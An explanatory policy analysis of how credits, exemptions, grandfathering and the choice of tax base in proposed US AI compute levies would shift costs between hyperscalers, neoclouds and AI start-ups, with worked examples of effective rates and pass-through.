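# How credits and exemptions in an AI compute or capability levy affect market concentration

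## What a compute or capability levy is, and who would pay it

A compute levy is a charge on AI computing resources or their use. A government might set it as a percentage of chip costs, a percentage of a data centre's revenue, or a fixed amount per unit of electricity or computation. A capability levy depends instead on how capable a model is, which officials could judge by tests or by a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. Members of the US Congress proposed several compute levies in 2026. Many of the proposals exempt some groups, such as small operators or owners of older equipment. These exemptions can matter as much as the rate because they determine which firms pay the levy.

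If a country charged a levy of 2% a year on the cost of AI chips, two developers that each owned chips costing $10 billion would each owe $200 million a year. Suppose the government also granted an annual credit equal to 2% of the cost of the chips a firm bought before a cut-off date. A developer that bought $8 billion of its chips before that date would subtract $160 million and pay $40 million. One that bought only $2 billion by then would subtract $40 million and pay $160 million. Although their chips cost the same, their bills would differ by $120 million a year because of when they bought them.

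It is less clear how much that gap would help the first developer pull ahead. Both firms pay the full 2% on the next chip they buy, so the credit does not make expansion cheaper for the first developer. But the credit leaves that developer with more cash, which matters most when its rival cannot easily borrow.

### What the levy can measure

A tax base is the activity or asset that a tax measures and prices (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The simplest base for a compute levy is hardware value. The owner pays a percentage of what its servers and chips cost. The Canadian province of Alberta chose this base for its data-centre levy. A levy on data-centre receipts takes a percentage of what customers pay for computing and storage. This is a gross receipts tax, which allows no deduction for wages or other business expenses, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington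 think tank. A data centre therefore owes the tax even if it runs at a loss.

Electricity is easier to count because utilities already meter it. However, a meter cannot separate AI work from ordinary web hosting. One House bill would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill's sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours.

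A levy on training operations counts FLOP (floating-point operations), the arithmetic steps that chips perform while a model learns. The National Law Review describes a version that also counts the operations needed to run the finished model and charges the model provider. A capability levy can also use training compute as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold this way to identify general-purpose models for stricter safety duties.

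A levy based on usage could count tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Providers already bill by the token, so the records exist. But as the National Law Review notes, a less efficient model can use far more tokens on the same task, so the tax would depend on which model a business uses.

A levy on company shares takes part of a firm's stock, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for large AI companies. A levy on measured capability would rise with a model's test scores, but none of the current US measures works this way. Faivre and Cen discuss a related policy, a tax reduction for models that do well on safety or fairness benchmarks, and warn that firms may learn to satisfy the test while changing little else. A charge on high scores would instead encourage firms to make their models underperform on the test.

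### From the chip to the user

Who pays depends partly on where the levy applies in the AI supply chain. A data centre owner buys and installs chips, and a cloud provider rents out time on them. A developer uses that time to train and run a model, and users pay the developer for the model's output, either directly or through another company's product.

Some firms operate at one link of this chain and others at nearly all of them. A hyperscaler runs very large data centres for itself and for customers; the usual examples are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. It can own chips, rent some of them out and train its own models on the rest. A neocloud is a younger company whose main business is renting out AI chips it owns. Challengers are smaller developers that already compete with the established ones (incumbents), and they may own some chips and rent others. An entrant is a firm not yet in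 the market, and it will often start by renting all its chips.

Contracts can make it unclear who should pay. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the white paper behind the most prominent Senate plan, describes a hyperscaler that does not own a data centre but commits, before it is built, to lease all of its servers for many years. In another case, a company runs its own AI service on its own machines, so there is no sale for a receipts tax to apply to. The staff would tax the "data center operator", generally the party that runs the facility and can sell its services, with extra rules for the largest firms.

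The developer link is also hard to define. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model (trains it a little further for a special purpose) should count as a developer. Nearly all downstream companies do some fine-tuning, so a levy on every kind of training would reach them too, and might push them towards off-the-shelf models that suit their customers less well.

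The firm that sends the payment may also not be the one that bears the levy. Economists use "incidence" to mean who bears a tax after prices adjust. If a neocloud owes $10 million and raises its prices so that customers pay $7 million more for the same computing, the customers bear 70% of the levy. A start-up that rents chips can therefore bear much of the levy on the computing it uses without filing a return. This limits how much a small-firm exemption can help the start-up, because the exemption doesn't remove the levy passed on in its cloud bill.

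### How the reliefs differ

Suppose a firm owns chips that cost $1 billion and the levy is again 2%, so that it owes $20 million before any relief.

A credit, or offset, reduces the amount a firm owes on the levy, or on another tax because it paid the levy. If a firm owes a $20 million levy and the government credits $5 million that it spent on power lines, the firm pays $15 million. A start-up that owes $2 million could use only $2 million of the same credit, unless the credit is refundable, in which case the government pays the start-up the other $3 million.

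An exemption leaves a firm, asset or activity outside the levy. If a firm has $1 billion of chips and $200 million of them are exempt because they are used for university research, a 2% levy applies to the remaining $800 million, and the firm pays $16 million.

An allowance is a fixed amount that every firm subtracts from its base before calculating the levy. (In a permit scheme, an allowance is instead the right to use one unit.) With an allowance of $100 million, the firm pays on $900 million and owes $18 million, while a rival with $100 million of chips owes nothing. An exemption for firms with up to $100 million of chips would also leave that rival owing nothing. But if the rival grew to $101 million, it would lose the exemption and owe $2.02 million, compared with $20,000 under the allowance. Economists call a threshold where the amount owed jumps like this a notch.

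Grandfathering is lighter treatment for assets, contracts or market positions that existed before a set date. Suppose a firm would owe $20 million at the full rate, but half its chips predate the cut-off and are taxed at half the rate. It owes $5 million on the old chips and $10 million on the new ones, or $15 million in all. Such cut-offs are common in current proposals. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Mark Warner, would withdraw a tax break only from property that enters service after the bill becomes law.

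The power-line credit and the grandfathering both cut the bill to $15 million, but they are open to different firms. A rival can still earn the credit by spending money, but it is too late to buy chips before the grandfathering cut-off. The legal label is a poor guide to which firms can qualify, since the relief for the two developers above was legally a credit but worked like grandfathering.

The effective rate puts all the reliefs on one scale. It is the levy a firm actually pays, divided by its whole tax base before reliefs. Write *t* for the rate, *B* for the full base, *E* for exempt assets, *A* for the allowance and *C* for the credit. A firm large enough to use every relief in full pays

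*t* × (*B* − *E* − *A*) − *C*

and dividing that by *B* gives its effective rate. The two developers face effective rates of 0.4% and 1.6% under the same 2% levy. A $100 million allowance brings the rate down to 1% for a firm with $200 million of chips, but only to 1.98% for a firm with $10 billion, so a fixed sum favours the small. Relief in proportion to past purchases has no such tilt: it favours whoever bought early, at any size.

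Effective levy rates measure the burden on each firm. To measure market concentration, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. A market of five firms with 20% each has an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one firm grows to 40% and the other four shrink to 15% each, the HHI rises to 40² + 4 × 15² = 2,500. The result depends on how the market is defined. For example, a levy could raise the HHI for cloud rental while leaving it unchanged for AI models.

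### What the levy is for

Supporters say AI levies can raise revenue, correct harm and share out the gains from AI. A credit or exemption that suits one of these purposes can defeat another. Faivre and Cen make versions of all three claims, and want some of the revenue to pay for auditors, testing and expert staff for AI oversight.

The rate of a levy meant to correct harm should be close to the cost that the activity imposes on other people, such as higher power bills for households near a data centre. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Grandfathering is hard to justify under such a tax, because a kilowatt-hour strains the grid just as much when an old chip uses it. The exception is a levy on buying chips, where exempting past purchases doesn't weaken the effect on behaviour because nobody can undo them.

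If the aim is revenue, old equipment is convenient to tax because its owners have already bought it and can't avoid the levy by deciding not to buy. Exempting it means charging a higher rate on everything else or raising less money. The arguments for exempting it anyway are that investors relied on the earlier rules, so taxing them would be unfair, and that taxing past investment might discourage future investment. A small-firm exemption loses little revenue by comparison if a few large companies account for most of the tax base.

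If the levy is meant to share the gains from AI, that is a reason to charge whoever has made them. This supports relief for a start-up with no profits and counts against relief for firms that profited from buying chips early.

These aims also conflict. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. Instead of singling out AI, they would prefer to tax capital income in general more effectively.

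The white paper from the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff is mainly about raising revenue to benefit workers and communities. The staff expect a tax "borne primarily by new data centers" to fall most heavily on hyperscalers, because they are doing most of the building. That is plausible in total dollars, but a challenger opening its first data centre could face a higher effective rate, because it has no old assets to exempt and pays in full. The staff partly address this by withholding the relief for older assets from "the largest actors", but a mid-sized operator with old machines would still have an advantage over a new entrant.

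Faivre and Cen also warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to shape exemptions and credits in their own favour, protecting incumbents and moving costs onto smaller firms. They cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates. That evidence concerns company taxes in general, and nobody can yet run the same test on a compute levy.

### Where the measures stand in December 2026

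The United States has no federal compute levy. Among the American measures here, Virginia's has gone furthest. The state's lawmakers sent the governor a budget containing the country's first electricity tax on data centres, according to Koklanaris's *Virginia Budget Keeps Data Center Break But Adds Energy Tax* (2026). The most recent overviews of the federal plans are from two law firms: Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) and Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

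Several of the plans would withdraw existing tax breaks, with or without a new levy. These include bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years, and Opportunity Zones, which are designated areas where investors pay less capital gains tax.

| US measure | What it would do | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax | Tax the electricity that data centres use | Passed by lawmakers; sent to the governor on 22 June 2026 | Koklanaris |
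| Wyden draft | Tax data-centre receipts, at a higher rate for centres that hyperscalers use; end several tax breaks | Proposed: discussion draft | Mayer Brown |
| Gallego plan | Tax data-centre gross revenue at 10%; end tax breaks | Proposed: policy paper | Mayer Brown |
| Moreno bill (RECLAIM Act) | Tax away 100% of state and local incentives for large AI data centres | Proposed: Senate bill | Akin |
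| Salinas bill (H.R. 10102) | Charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres over 1 megawatt | Proposed: House bill | Leddy |
| Casar bill (H.R. 10044) | Tax tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | Proposed: House bill | Leddy |
| Sanders bill (S. 4825) | Take a one-time tax in shares from large AI companies for a public fund | Proposed: Senate bill | Faivre and Cen |
| Warner bill (S. 5054) | End bonus depreciation for AI data centres, except those with a strong green-building rating | Proposed: Senate bill | Mayer Brown |
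| McDonald Rivet bill | End bonus depreciation and Opportunity Zone benefits for data centres over 50 megawatts | Proposed: House bill | Akin |
| Hawley bill | End Opportunity Zone benefits for data centres | Proposed: Senate bill | Akin |

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects of these plans. Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which data centres and electricity prices were prominent issues. Voters also favoured limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November, according to Ballotpedia figures that Akin cites. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax law, from January 2027. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Senators Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren released the draft with him.

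A chairmanship does not ensure that a bill becomes law. Members will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress. Democrats expect 55 or 56 Senate seats, so under the ordinary rules they would need four or five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal laws, needs only a simple majority, but President Donald Trump could veto the result. Mayer Brown thinks the plans are unlikely to pass on their own and that Congress is more likely to add one to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the renewal of highway spending, which needs over $100 billion in new revenue.

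Akin thinks withdrawing tax breaks would be easier than introducing a new excise tax, partly because Republicans such as Bernie Moreno and Josh Hawley have bills of their own. Both firms advise businesses on this kind of legislation, so they have some interest in warning about it, though the Republican bills do exist.

Two later events point in the same general direction, but neither created a levy. In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for an energy bill that would make data centres over 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The bill now awaits the House. On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, but he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers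 in other countries*.

The August white paper gave a "low single-digit rate", but Wyden's draft lists the rate as to be determined. *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, a critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the total tax burden could exceed 100% of profits in some parts of the country. Whether it would depends on the missing rate and on each operator's profit margin. A 3% tax on receipts takes 60% of the profit of a firm with a 5% margin, and 10% of the profit of a firm with a 30% margin.

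## How the choice of tax base divides the burden between owners and renters of compute

If one AI developer owns its data centre and another rents an identical one, the choice of tax base can give them very different tax bills. Suppose each data centre holds $5 billion of servers and chips and draws 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the renter pays a neocloud $2 billion a year. The table shows what each company would owe directly, before any credit or exemption. The hardware and receipts rates are illustrative, while the electricity rate comes from the Salinas bill.

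| Tax base | Developer that owns | Neocloud | Developer that rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, at 2% of cost | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing directly |
| Receipts, at 3% | Nothing, because it sells no computing | $60 million | Nothing directly |
| Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $15 million | $15 million | Nothing directly |
| Training operations | Pays for its training runs | Nothing | Pays the same for the same runs |
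| Tokens | Pays for its model's output | Nothing | Pays the same for the same output |
| Capability | Pays according to its model's score | Nothing | Pays the same for the same score |

The neocloud can also pass on some of the levy by raising the rent, so a renting developer that owes nothing directly may still bear part of it.

### Hardware and electricity

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts tax options by who pays. Operators, owners, investors and cloud providers pay the data-centre taxes. Operators also pay the chip taxes, along with chip importers and exporters.

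Under a hardware levy, an owner and a neocloud owe the same amount if they paid the same price for their chips. But some hyperscalers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips, so the cost on their books leaves out much of the profit that a chip seller such as Nvidia would add. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, a 2% annual levy on cost is $200 for the company that designed it and $600 for a neocloud that bought it. The government could tax the chip's estimated market value instead, but that value is hard to establish for a chip that few outsiders buy.

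An electricity levy avoids this problem because a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever made the chip, but it favours firms with newer equipment. If a new chip completes a job with one kilowatt-hour and an older chip needs two, the owner of the older chip pays twice as much tax for the same work. A firm that can afford to replace its chips often will pay less tax per unit of computing than a rival that keeps them longer.

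The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (Office of Rep. Salinas, 2026) would be a lighter charge than most receipts taxes. In the example, it costs the neocloud $15 million, or 0.75% of its rent. Salinas expects the bill to raise $1.76 billion a year nationally, which is about 0.25% of the roughly $700 billion that the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff says hyperscalers are set to spend on data centres in 2026. One fifth of the revenue would go to the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.

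Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested an energy tax that rises with the size of the data centre. Jacobs quotes her in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* as saying "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". But the size of a building is a poor measure of the size of the firms that use it. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips in a very large data centre could help pay the top rate, while a much richer company with several medium-sized sites would pay a lower one.

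Virginia added an electricity tax but kept its sales and use tax exemption for certain data-centre equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). This combination most favours operators that buy new equipment often, because they save sales tax on each purchase and then use less electricity for each job.

### Training operations, tokens and capability

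Levies on training, tokens or capability charge the developer the same amount whether it owns or rents its chips. They can still burden challengers more than incumbents, because a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its customers. If two developers each owe $10 million on equal training runs, the levy comes to 10 cents per customer for an incumbent with 100 million customers and $10 for a challenger with one million. A levy on test scores would have the same effect whenever a challenger's model scored as well as an incumbent's but had fewer sales.

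None of the US measures listed earlier taxes capability, whether measured by test scores or by training compute. Ramzanali's catalogue also has no separate group for capability. Its six groups are data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, automation, and general tax reforms.

A token tax grows with a developer's output, so a challenger with few customers would owe little, which is an advantage over a levy on training. But a flat charge per token would fall hardest, relative to sales, on firms that compete by offering smaller, cheaper models. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 20% to the price of a model that sells for 50 cents per million, but only 1% to the price of one that sells for $10. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this.

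Legislators would also have to decide whether a token tax, such as the one in the Casar bill, should count only the tokens that a provider sells or all the tokens that its models produce. A tax on sales would miss the tokens that a company gives away to users of its own search engine, but it would reach a small developer that sells the same kind of answers. A tax on all tokens produced would treat the two alike, but officials would need a company's internal records to check the count.

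### The Wyden and Gallego receipts taxes

Wyden's proposal is the most detailed of the federal plans for a new levy. The August white paper calls it a "Data Center Public Investment excise tax" and would apply it to the gross receipts of data centres in the United States. The operator would owe the tax, not a landlord that only owns the building. The tax would exclude internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments at companies that do not sell AI or cloud services, and small local operators that do not serve hyperscalers. For all but the largest firms, it would also be reduced in proportion to equipment that predates 2024.

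In August, the staff had not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve US customers. If the tax left them out, a company with sites in several countries could move some work abroad more easily than a start-up that depends on a single American supplier. But the staff would tax services that data centres in space provide to US customers, if necessary by withholding tax from the customers' payments.

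The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced the draft legislation on 23 October. The draft keeps the receipts tax and still withdraws bonus depreciation and Opportunity Zone benefits from data centres. Mayer Brown reports that it leaves the tax rate open and adds a higher rate for data centres that hyperscalers use. The draft also denies data centres the research credit, a tax reduction for research spending. The August paper had not named this credit, but Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, had suggested looking at it in comments on that paper.

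The draft also narrows a provision on real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that own property and can deduct the dividends they pay to investors, so they owe little or no corporate income tax. The August paper would have ended this treatment for the rent on all new data centres. According to the Cato Institute, the draft ends it only for REITs with less than 80% of their stock on a public exchange, and only for newly acquired data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. The change therefore favours established landlords with listed shares, which would keep the tax advantage, over younger ones that raise money privately. It could also raise rents for neoclouds that lease from private landlords.

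Neither the committee's announcement nor Mayer Brown's summary mentions the August paper's rules for companies that supply their own computing. The thresholds below come from that paper, and the final bill may use different ones.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposes a much higher tax of 10% on gross revenue. His plan would also end bonus depreciation and Opportunity Zone benefits for data centres, so an operator would face both the levy and more income tax while still building.

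### Why equal receipts can mean unequal burdens

If prices stay the same, a receipts tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin. A 3% tax takes 30% of profit at a 10% margin and 7.5% at a 40% margin. Gallego's 10% tax would take all of the profit at a 10% margin and a quarter of it at a 40% margin.

The neocloud in the example could easily be in the weaker position. Suppose its $2 billion of rent has to cover $1 billion a year for wear and replacement of the equipment, $500 million for running costs such as electricity and wages, and $300 million of interest. Its profit is then $200 million, and a 3% tax on the rent takes $60 million, or 30%, of it. A hyperscaler that built the same data centre with its own cash would pay no interest. If it charged the same rent, it would earn $500 million and owe the same $60 million, which is 12% of its profit.

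Receipts taxes can also favour companies that own several stages of production. The Tax Foundation warns of "tax pyramiding", where a tax applies to every sale along a supply chain. For example, a landlord might sell $300 million of powered space to a neocloud, which sells $1 billion of computing to a reseller, which sells it to start-ups for $1.2 billion. A 3% tax on all three sales would raise $75 million, but a single company that did all three jobs would owe only $36 million, because it would pay tax only on the final sale. The Wyden plan should mostly avoid this because it makes one operator liable for each data centre.

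A receipts tax is harder to apply to companies that use their own data centres. The owner in the example owes nothing under a simple receipts tax, because the billions it may earn from its AI products are receipts from another business. The neocloud owes $60 million on the same machines and will try to recover some of that from the developer that rents them. A tax that Congress aimed at the largest technology companies could therefore give them an advantage over competitors that rent.

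Public Citizen supports the receipts tax but also urges the committee to add a tax on energy. Taxing electricity would reach a company that supplies its own compute without requiring an estimate of what it would have charged itself. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, though, that company would pay only $15 million, a fifth of the $75 million the neocloud would pay under both taxes.

### How Wyden's rules for self-supply would work

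In the August paper, the committee staff propose a direct remedy they call a "deemed minimum gross receipts system", which estimates what a data centre would have earned if it had sold its services at a normal price. The procedure has four steps, and the staff offer the dollar thresholds as examples.

1. Check whether the operator has data-centre assets with an original cost of more than $25 billion. If it does, the rules cover every data centre that it owns, leases or operates.
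2. If it does not, check whether a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services uses more than half of this data centre's services. If so, the rules cover this data centre.
3. Add up a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry.
4. Compare the result with the data centre's actual receipts and tax whichever is greater.

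The rules would also apply when a very large company controls a data centre through loans, guarantees or similar arrangements without formally owning it.

Suppose the developer that owns its data centre is a hyperscaler with well over $25 billion of such assets. The staff do not say what portion of the equipment's cost would count each year or how large the markup would be. If one fifth counts and the markup is 20%, the $5 billion of equipment contributes $1 billion, running costs add $500 million, and the markup brings the deemed receipts to $1.8 billion. The actual receipts are zero, so the hyperscaler pays 3% of the deemed receipts, or $54 million.

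This is a large improvement on zero and fairly close to the neocloud's $60 million. The remaining gap comes from the markup. The neocloud's rent has to cover interest as well as profit, so the neocloud pays tax on its borrowing costs, while the hyperscaler's deemed receipts include only the return the markup allows. A markup of one third would raise the deemed receipts to $2 billion and make the two bills equal, and a higher markup would make the hyperscaler pay more than the neocloud. Officials would probably struggle to find a markup that suits all data centres, since interest rates and chip prices vary between firms and from year to year.

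### Where the remedy falls short

A developer that owns only one of these data centres has $5 billion of assets, far below the $25 billion test. If it uses the whole data centre for its own models and buys little computing elsewhere, the deemed minimum does not apply and it owes nothing. The neocloud that serves its rival still owes $60 million. The remedy brings hyperscalers into the tax but leaves mid-sized owners with an advantage over renters. Entrants can rarely use that advantage, because they would need to raise billions of dollars to build a data centre.

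The $25 billion test also creates a notch. A self-supplying developer with five of these data centres is right at the limit. It owes nothing just below the limit, but once it crosses, all five data centres come under the rules, with combined deemed receipts of $9 billion and a tax of $270 million a year. A developer near the limit would have a strong reason to delay its next purchase or rent the extra computing instead. Congress could soften the notch by taxing deemed receipts only in proportion to assets above $25 billion.

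The customer test, by contrast, is mainly meant to catch sales at artificially low prices. The renting developer in the example spends exactly $2 billion a year and uses the whole data centre, so its supplier, a neocloud, comes under the rules. The neocloud's tax stays the same at first, because the actual rent of $2 billion exceeds the deemed $1.8 billion. But if the neocloud had agreed to a rent of $1.7 billion in return for a long contract, and the developer spent another $300 million a year at other data centres, the developer would still meet the $2 billion test. The neocloud would then pay tax on $1.8 billion. It would owe an extra $3 million on money it never received, even if the discount was a normal commercial one.

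A large customer could also try to stay under the 50% line by spreading its work over several shared data centres. This would not save any tax if the customer paid normal prices, because the operators would still owe tax on their actual receipts. It would help only a customer that could buy computing for less, for example because it owned part of the supplier.

Taxing the greater of deemed and actual receipts each year can also overcharge data centres with uneven income. Suppose a data centre has deemed receipts of $1.8 billion in each of its first two years, and actual receipts of $1.2 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in the second. At 3%, it pays tax on $1.8 billion and then on $2.4 billion, for a total of $126 million. If it were taxed only on its actual receipts of $3.6 billion over the two years, it would pay $108 million.

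The staff say they may consider a "limited tax credit system" for this case. A full credit would let the operator subtract the extra $18 million from its second-year bill. The paper describes relief for a year of deemed receipts followed by a year of actual receipts, so it is unclear what would happen after three slow years in a row. New data centres often take time to fill, so this is a concern for a neocloud that builds for one very large customer. An established operator could more easily wait for the credit or go without it.

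### How a renting start-up comes to pay

To keep the same income after a receipts tax, a supplier has to raise its price by slightly more than the tax rate, because the tax also applies to the increase. For a tax rate *t*, the increase is *t* / (1 − *t*), or 3.1% for a 3% tax and 11.1% for Gallego's 10% tax.

A start-up with $10 million in sales might have a $4 million cloud bill and a profit of $1 million. If its supplier passes on a 3% tax in full, the cloud bill rises by about $124,000, or 12% of the start-up's profit. Under a 10% tax, the bill rises by about $444,000, or 44% of its profit. The start-up could raise its own prices, but not by much if it competes with a developer that owns its data centre and falls below the $25 billion test.

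Suppliers cannot always pass on the full amount. In a competitive market, the share of a small tax that reaches buyers is approximately

*S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, buyers bear 75% of the tax. If sellers cannot change supply at all, *S* is zero and they bear all of it themselves.

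The split between owners and renters therefore changes over time. An operator that has already filled a building with chips will usually keep renting them out even if the tax reduces its profit, so renters are protected at first. Over several years, operators can build fewer data centres, and prices rise as computing becomes scarcer. The split also depends on contracts, because a large developer may have fixed its price for years, while a start-up that pays by the hour would face any price rise immediately. But many commercial contracts let the supplier add new taxes to the bill, so a long contract does not always protect the renter.

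Digital services taxes, which several European countries have introduced on the receipts of large online platforms, give some idea of what suppliers do in practice. After the United Kingdom introduced a 2% tax in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. Austria taxes online advertising at 5%, and Google added 5% to its advertising prices there.

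These surcharges closely match the tax rates, but they don't prove that customers bore the whole tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so advertisers could respond to the fee by bidding less. Amazon's fees are more like a cloud provider's list prices, though Amazon might have raised them somewhat without the tax. Measuring who bore the tax would require comparing total prices with those in a similar market without it. The safest conclusion is that large suppliers with many small customers will try to pass on nearly all of a receipts tax.

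The British case also resembles the self-supply problem. The tax covered the fees that Amazon charged independent sellers on its marketplace, but not Amazon's sales of its own goods. Independent sellers therefore faced a higher fee when they competed with Amazon's own products. Under a receipts tax without deemed receipts, a developer could be in the same position if it rents computing from a hyperscaler that offers a competing model.

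### Cato's objection

In *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, Adam Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute argues that the Wyden tax would do the opposite of what its sponsors want, because if hyperscalers are the most profitable operators, a tax on revenue will burden their weaker competitors more heavily. To estimate the burden, he starts with Tax Foundation analyst Jared Walczak's model of a $1 billion data centre in 12 parts of the United States. The data centre has $220 million in revenue and a 15% margin, so its profit before tax is $33 million.

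Existing taxes already take from 24% of this profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California. Michel adds a 3% receipts tax, which costs $6.6 million, or one fifth of the profit, and brings the total in Santa Clara County to 100%. If the margin is 10% instead, the total exceeds 100% in four of the 12 places and 90% in eight.

There are good objections to the most alarming of these figures. Most of the burden in Walczak's model comes from property and electricity taxes, so Santa Clara County is expensive even without Wyden's plan. Michel also adds the full $6.6 million, although businesses can usually deduct excise taxes from their taxable profit. If this tax were deductible, deducting it at the 21% federal income tax rate would reduce its net cost to about $5.2 million and the total in Santa Clara County to about 96%. The calculation also assumes that the operator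 doesn't raise its prices. If it does, some of the tax shifts from the operator to its customers, including start-ups that rent compute.

These replies don't remove the objection about weaker competitors. The higher rate that Wyden added in October for data centres that hyperscalers use addresses it more directly, but margins may differ by more than the rates do. If a neocloud has a 10% margin and a hyperscaler has 40%, the hyperscaler's rate would have to be four times the neocloud's, for example 12% against 3%, to take the same share of profit.

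The higher rate might also fall on the wrong company. A neocloud that leases its data centre to a hyperscaler is the operator, so it would owe the tax unless the contract says otherwise. At an assumed rate of 6%, a neocloud with a 10% margin would lose 60% of its profit. However, neoclouds would have a reason to prefer customers that are not hyperscalers, which could help challengers by leaving more computing available to smaller developers.

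Michel prefers to rely on the income tax, which already applies to profits from AI. This would avoid the problem with margins and also the self-supply problem, since a company's profit includes whatever it gains from using its own machines. The main difficulty is timing. With bonus depreciation, a company that buys $5 billion of chips can deduct the full cost at once and may report little taxable profit while it is expanding. Wyden would end that deduction for data centres, and this part of his plan would work without a receipts tax. Companies can also shift profits to countries with lower taxes, which is one reason European governments turned to taxing digital receipts.

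### Exempting business purchases

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue for leaving business purchases out of taxes on AI. The usual reasoning comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that under certain conditions a government should not tax goods that businesses use to produce other goods. Suppose an accounting firm can do a job with $100 of AI services or $102 of other software. A 3% tax raises the price of the AI services to $103, so the firm buys the software. The job now costs $2 more than necessary, and the government collects nothing.

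A government could apply the exemption the way a value-added tax does, by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy. Suppose the two developers in the main example each sell $3 billion of AI services a year, including $1 billion to consumers. The neocloud adds 3% to its rent, and the renting developer reclaims it. Each developer then charges 3% on its consumer sales and sends the government $30 million. This removes the owner's advantage without anyone having to estimate what the owner would have charged itself for computing.

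The drawback is a much smaller base, so raising $60 million from each developer would take a rate of 6% instead of 3%. Companies could also avoid some of the tax by offering AI for free and earning money from advertising, which large platforms can do more easily than start-ups.

Another problem is that this tax would apply only to AI. Under a general value-added tax, consumers still pay tax on products that businesses make with AI. The United States has no such tax, so AI that an American company uses to make cars or process insurance claims would go untaxed. That may be acceptable if the only aim is to raise revenue at low cost. It suits Wyden's plan less well, because he wants the money from data centres to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and those losses would come largely from business use.

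Diamond and Mirrlees's result, the theory behind the exemption, holds only if firms earn no large profits beyond a normal return or the government can tax such profits separately. If a few hyperscalers earn high profits because competitors can't get enough chips, a tax on their computing could recover some of that money. Whether it recovers enough to justify the higher costs for everybody else depends on how much of the tax the hyperscalers can pass on to their customers.

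## Exempting data centres and chips bought before a cut-off date

After choosing a tax base, legislators must decide how to treat the data centres and chips that firms already own. If the levy exempts these, firms that enter the market later pay a charge that their established rivals partly avoid.

### Reliance and windfalls

The usual argument for exempting old assets is that their owners relied on the law at the time they bought them. Suppose a neocloud borrowed money in 2025 to buy $1 billion of chips and promised them to a customer at a fixed price until 2029. If the contract doesn't let it pass new taxes on to the customer, a receipts tax that starts in 2027 comes out of its profit. Lenders may then charge more to finance the next data centre, because the government could do this again.

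Exempting data centres and chips bought before the cut-off date need not weaken a levy meant to slow construction, but it removes the levy's influence on decisions their owners still have to make, such as when to replace the chips.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow answered the reliance argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) by treating a change in the law as a business risk, like a fall in demand. He argued that investors who expect the government to protect them from this risk will take too little account of the harm that might lead to new rules. His argument is more convincing for recent purchases, because a company that built data centres in 2026, amid public anger over electricity prices, could have seen a tax coming, while one that built in 2019 could hardly have done so.

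Exempt owners can end up better off than they would be with no levy. Suppose a 3% receipts tax applies only to new data centres, and their operators raise prices by 3.1% to cover it. The owner of an exempt data centre with $1 billion of annual receipts can charge the same higher prices and keep the extra $31 million a year. This depends on new data centres setting the market price, which is likely while demand is growing quickly but not when there is spare capacity. When they do, start-ups that rent computing pay more, and part of the extra money goes to established suppliers instead of the government.

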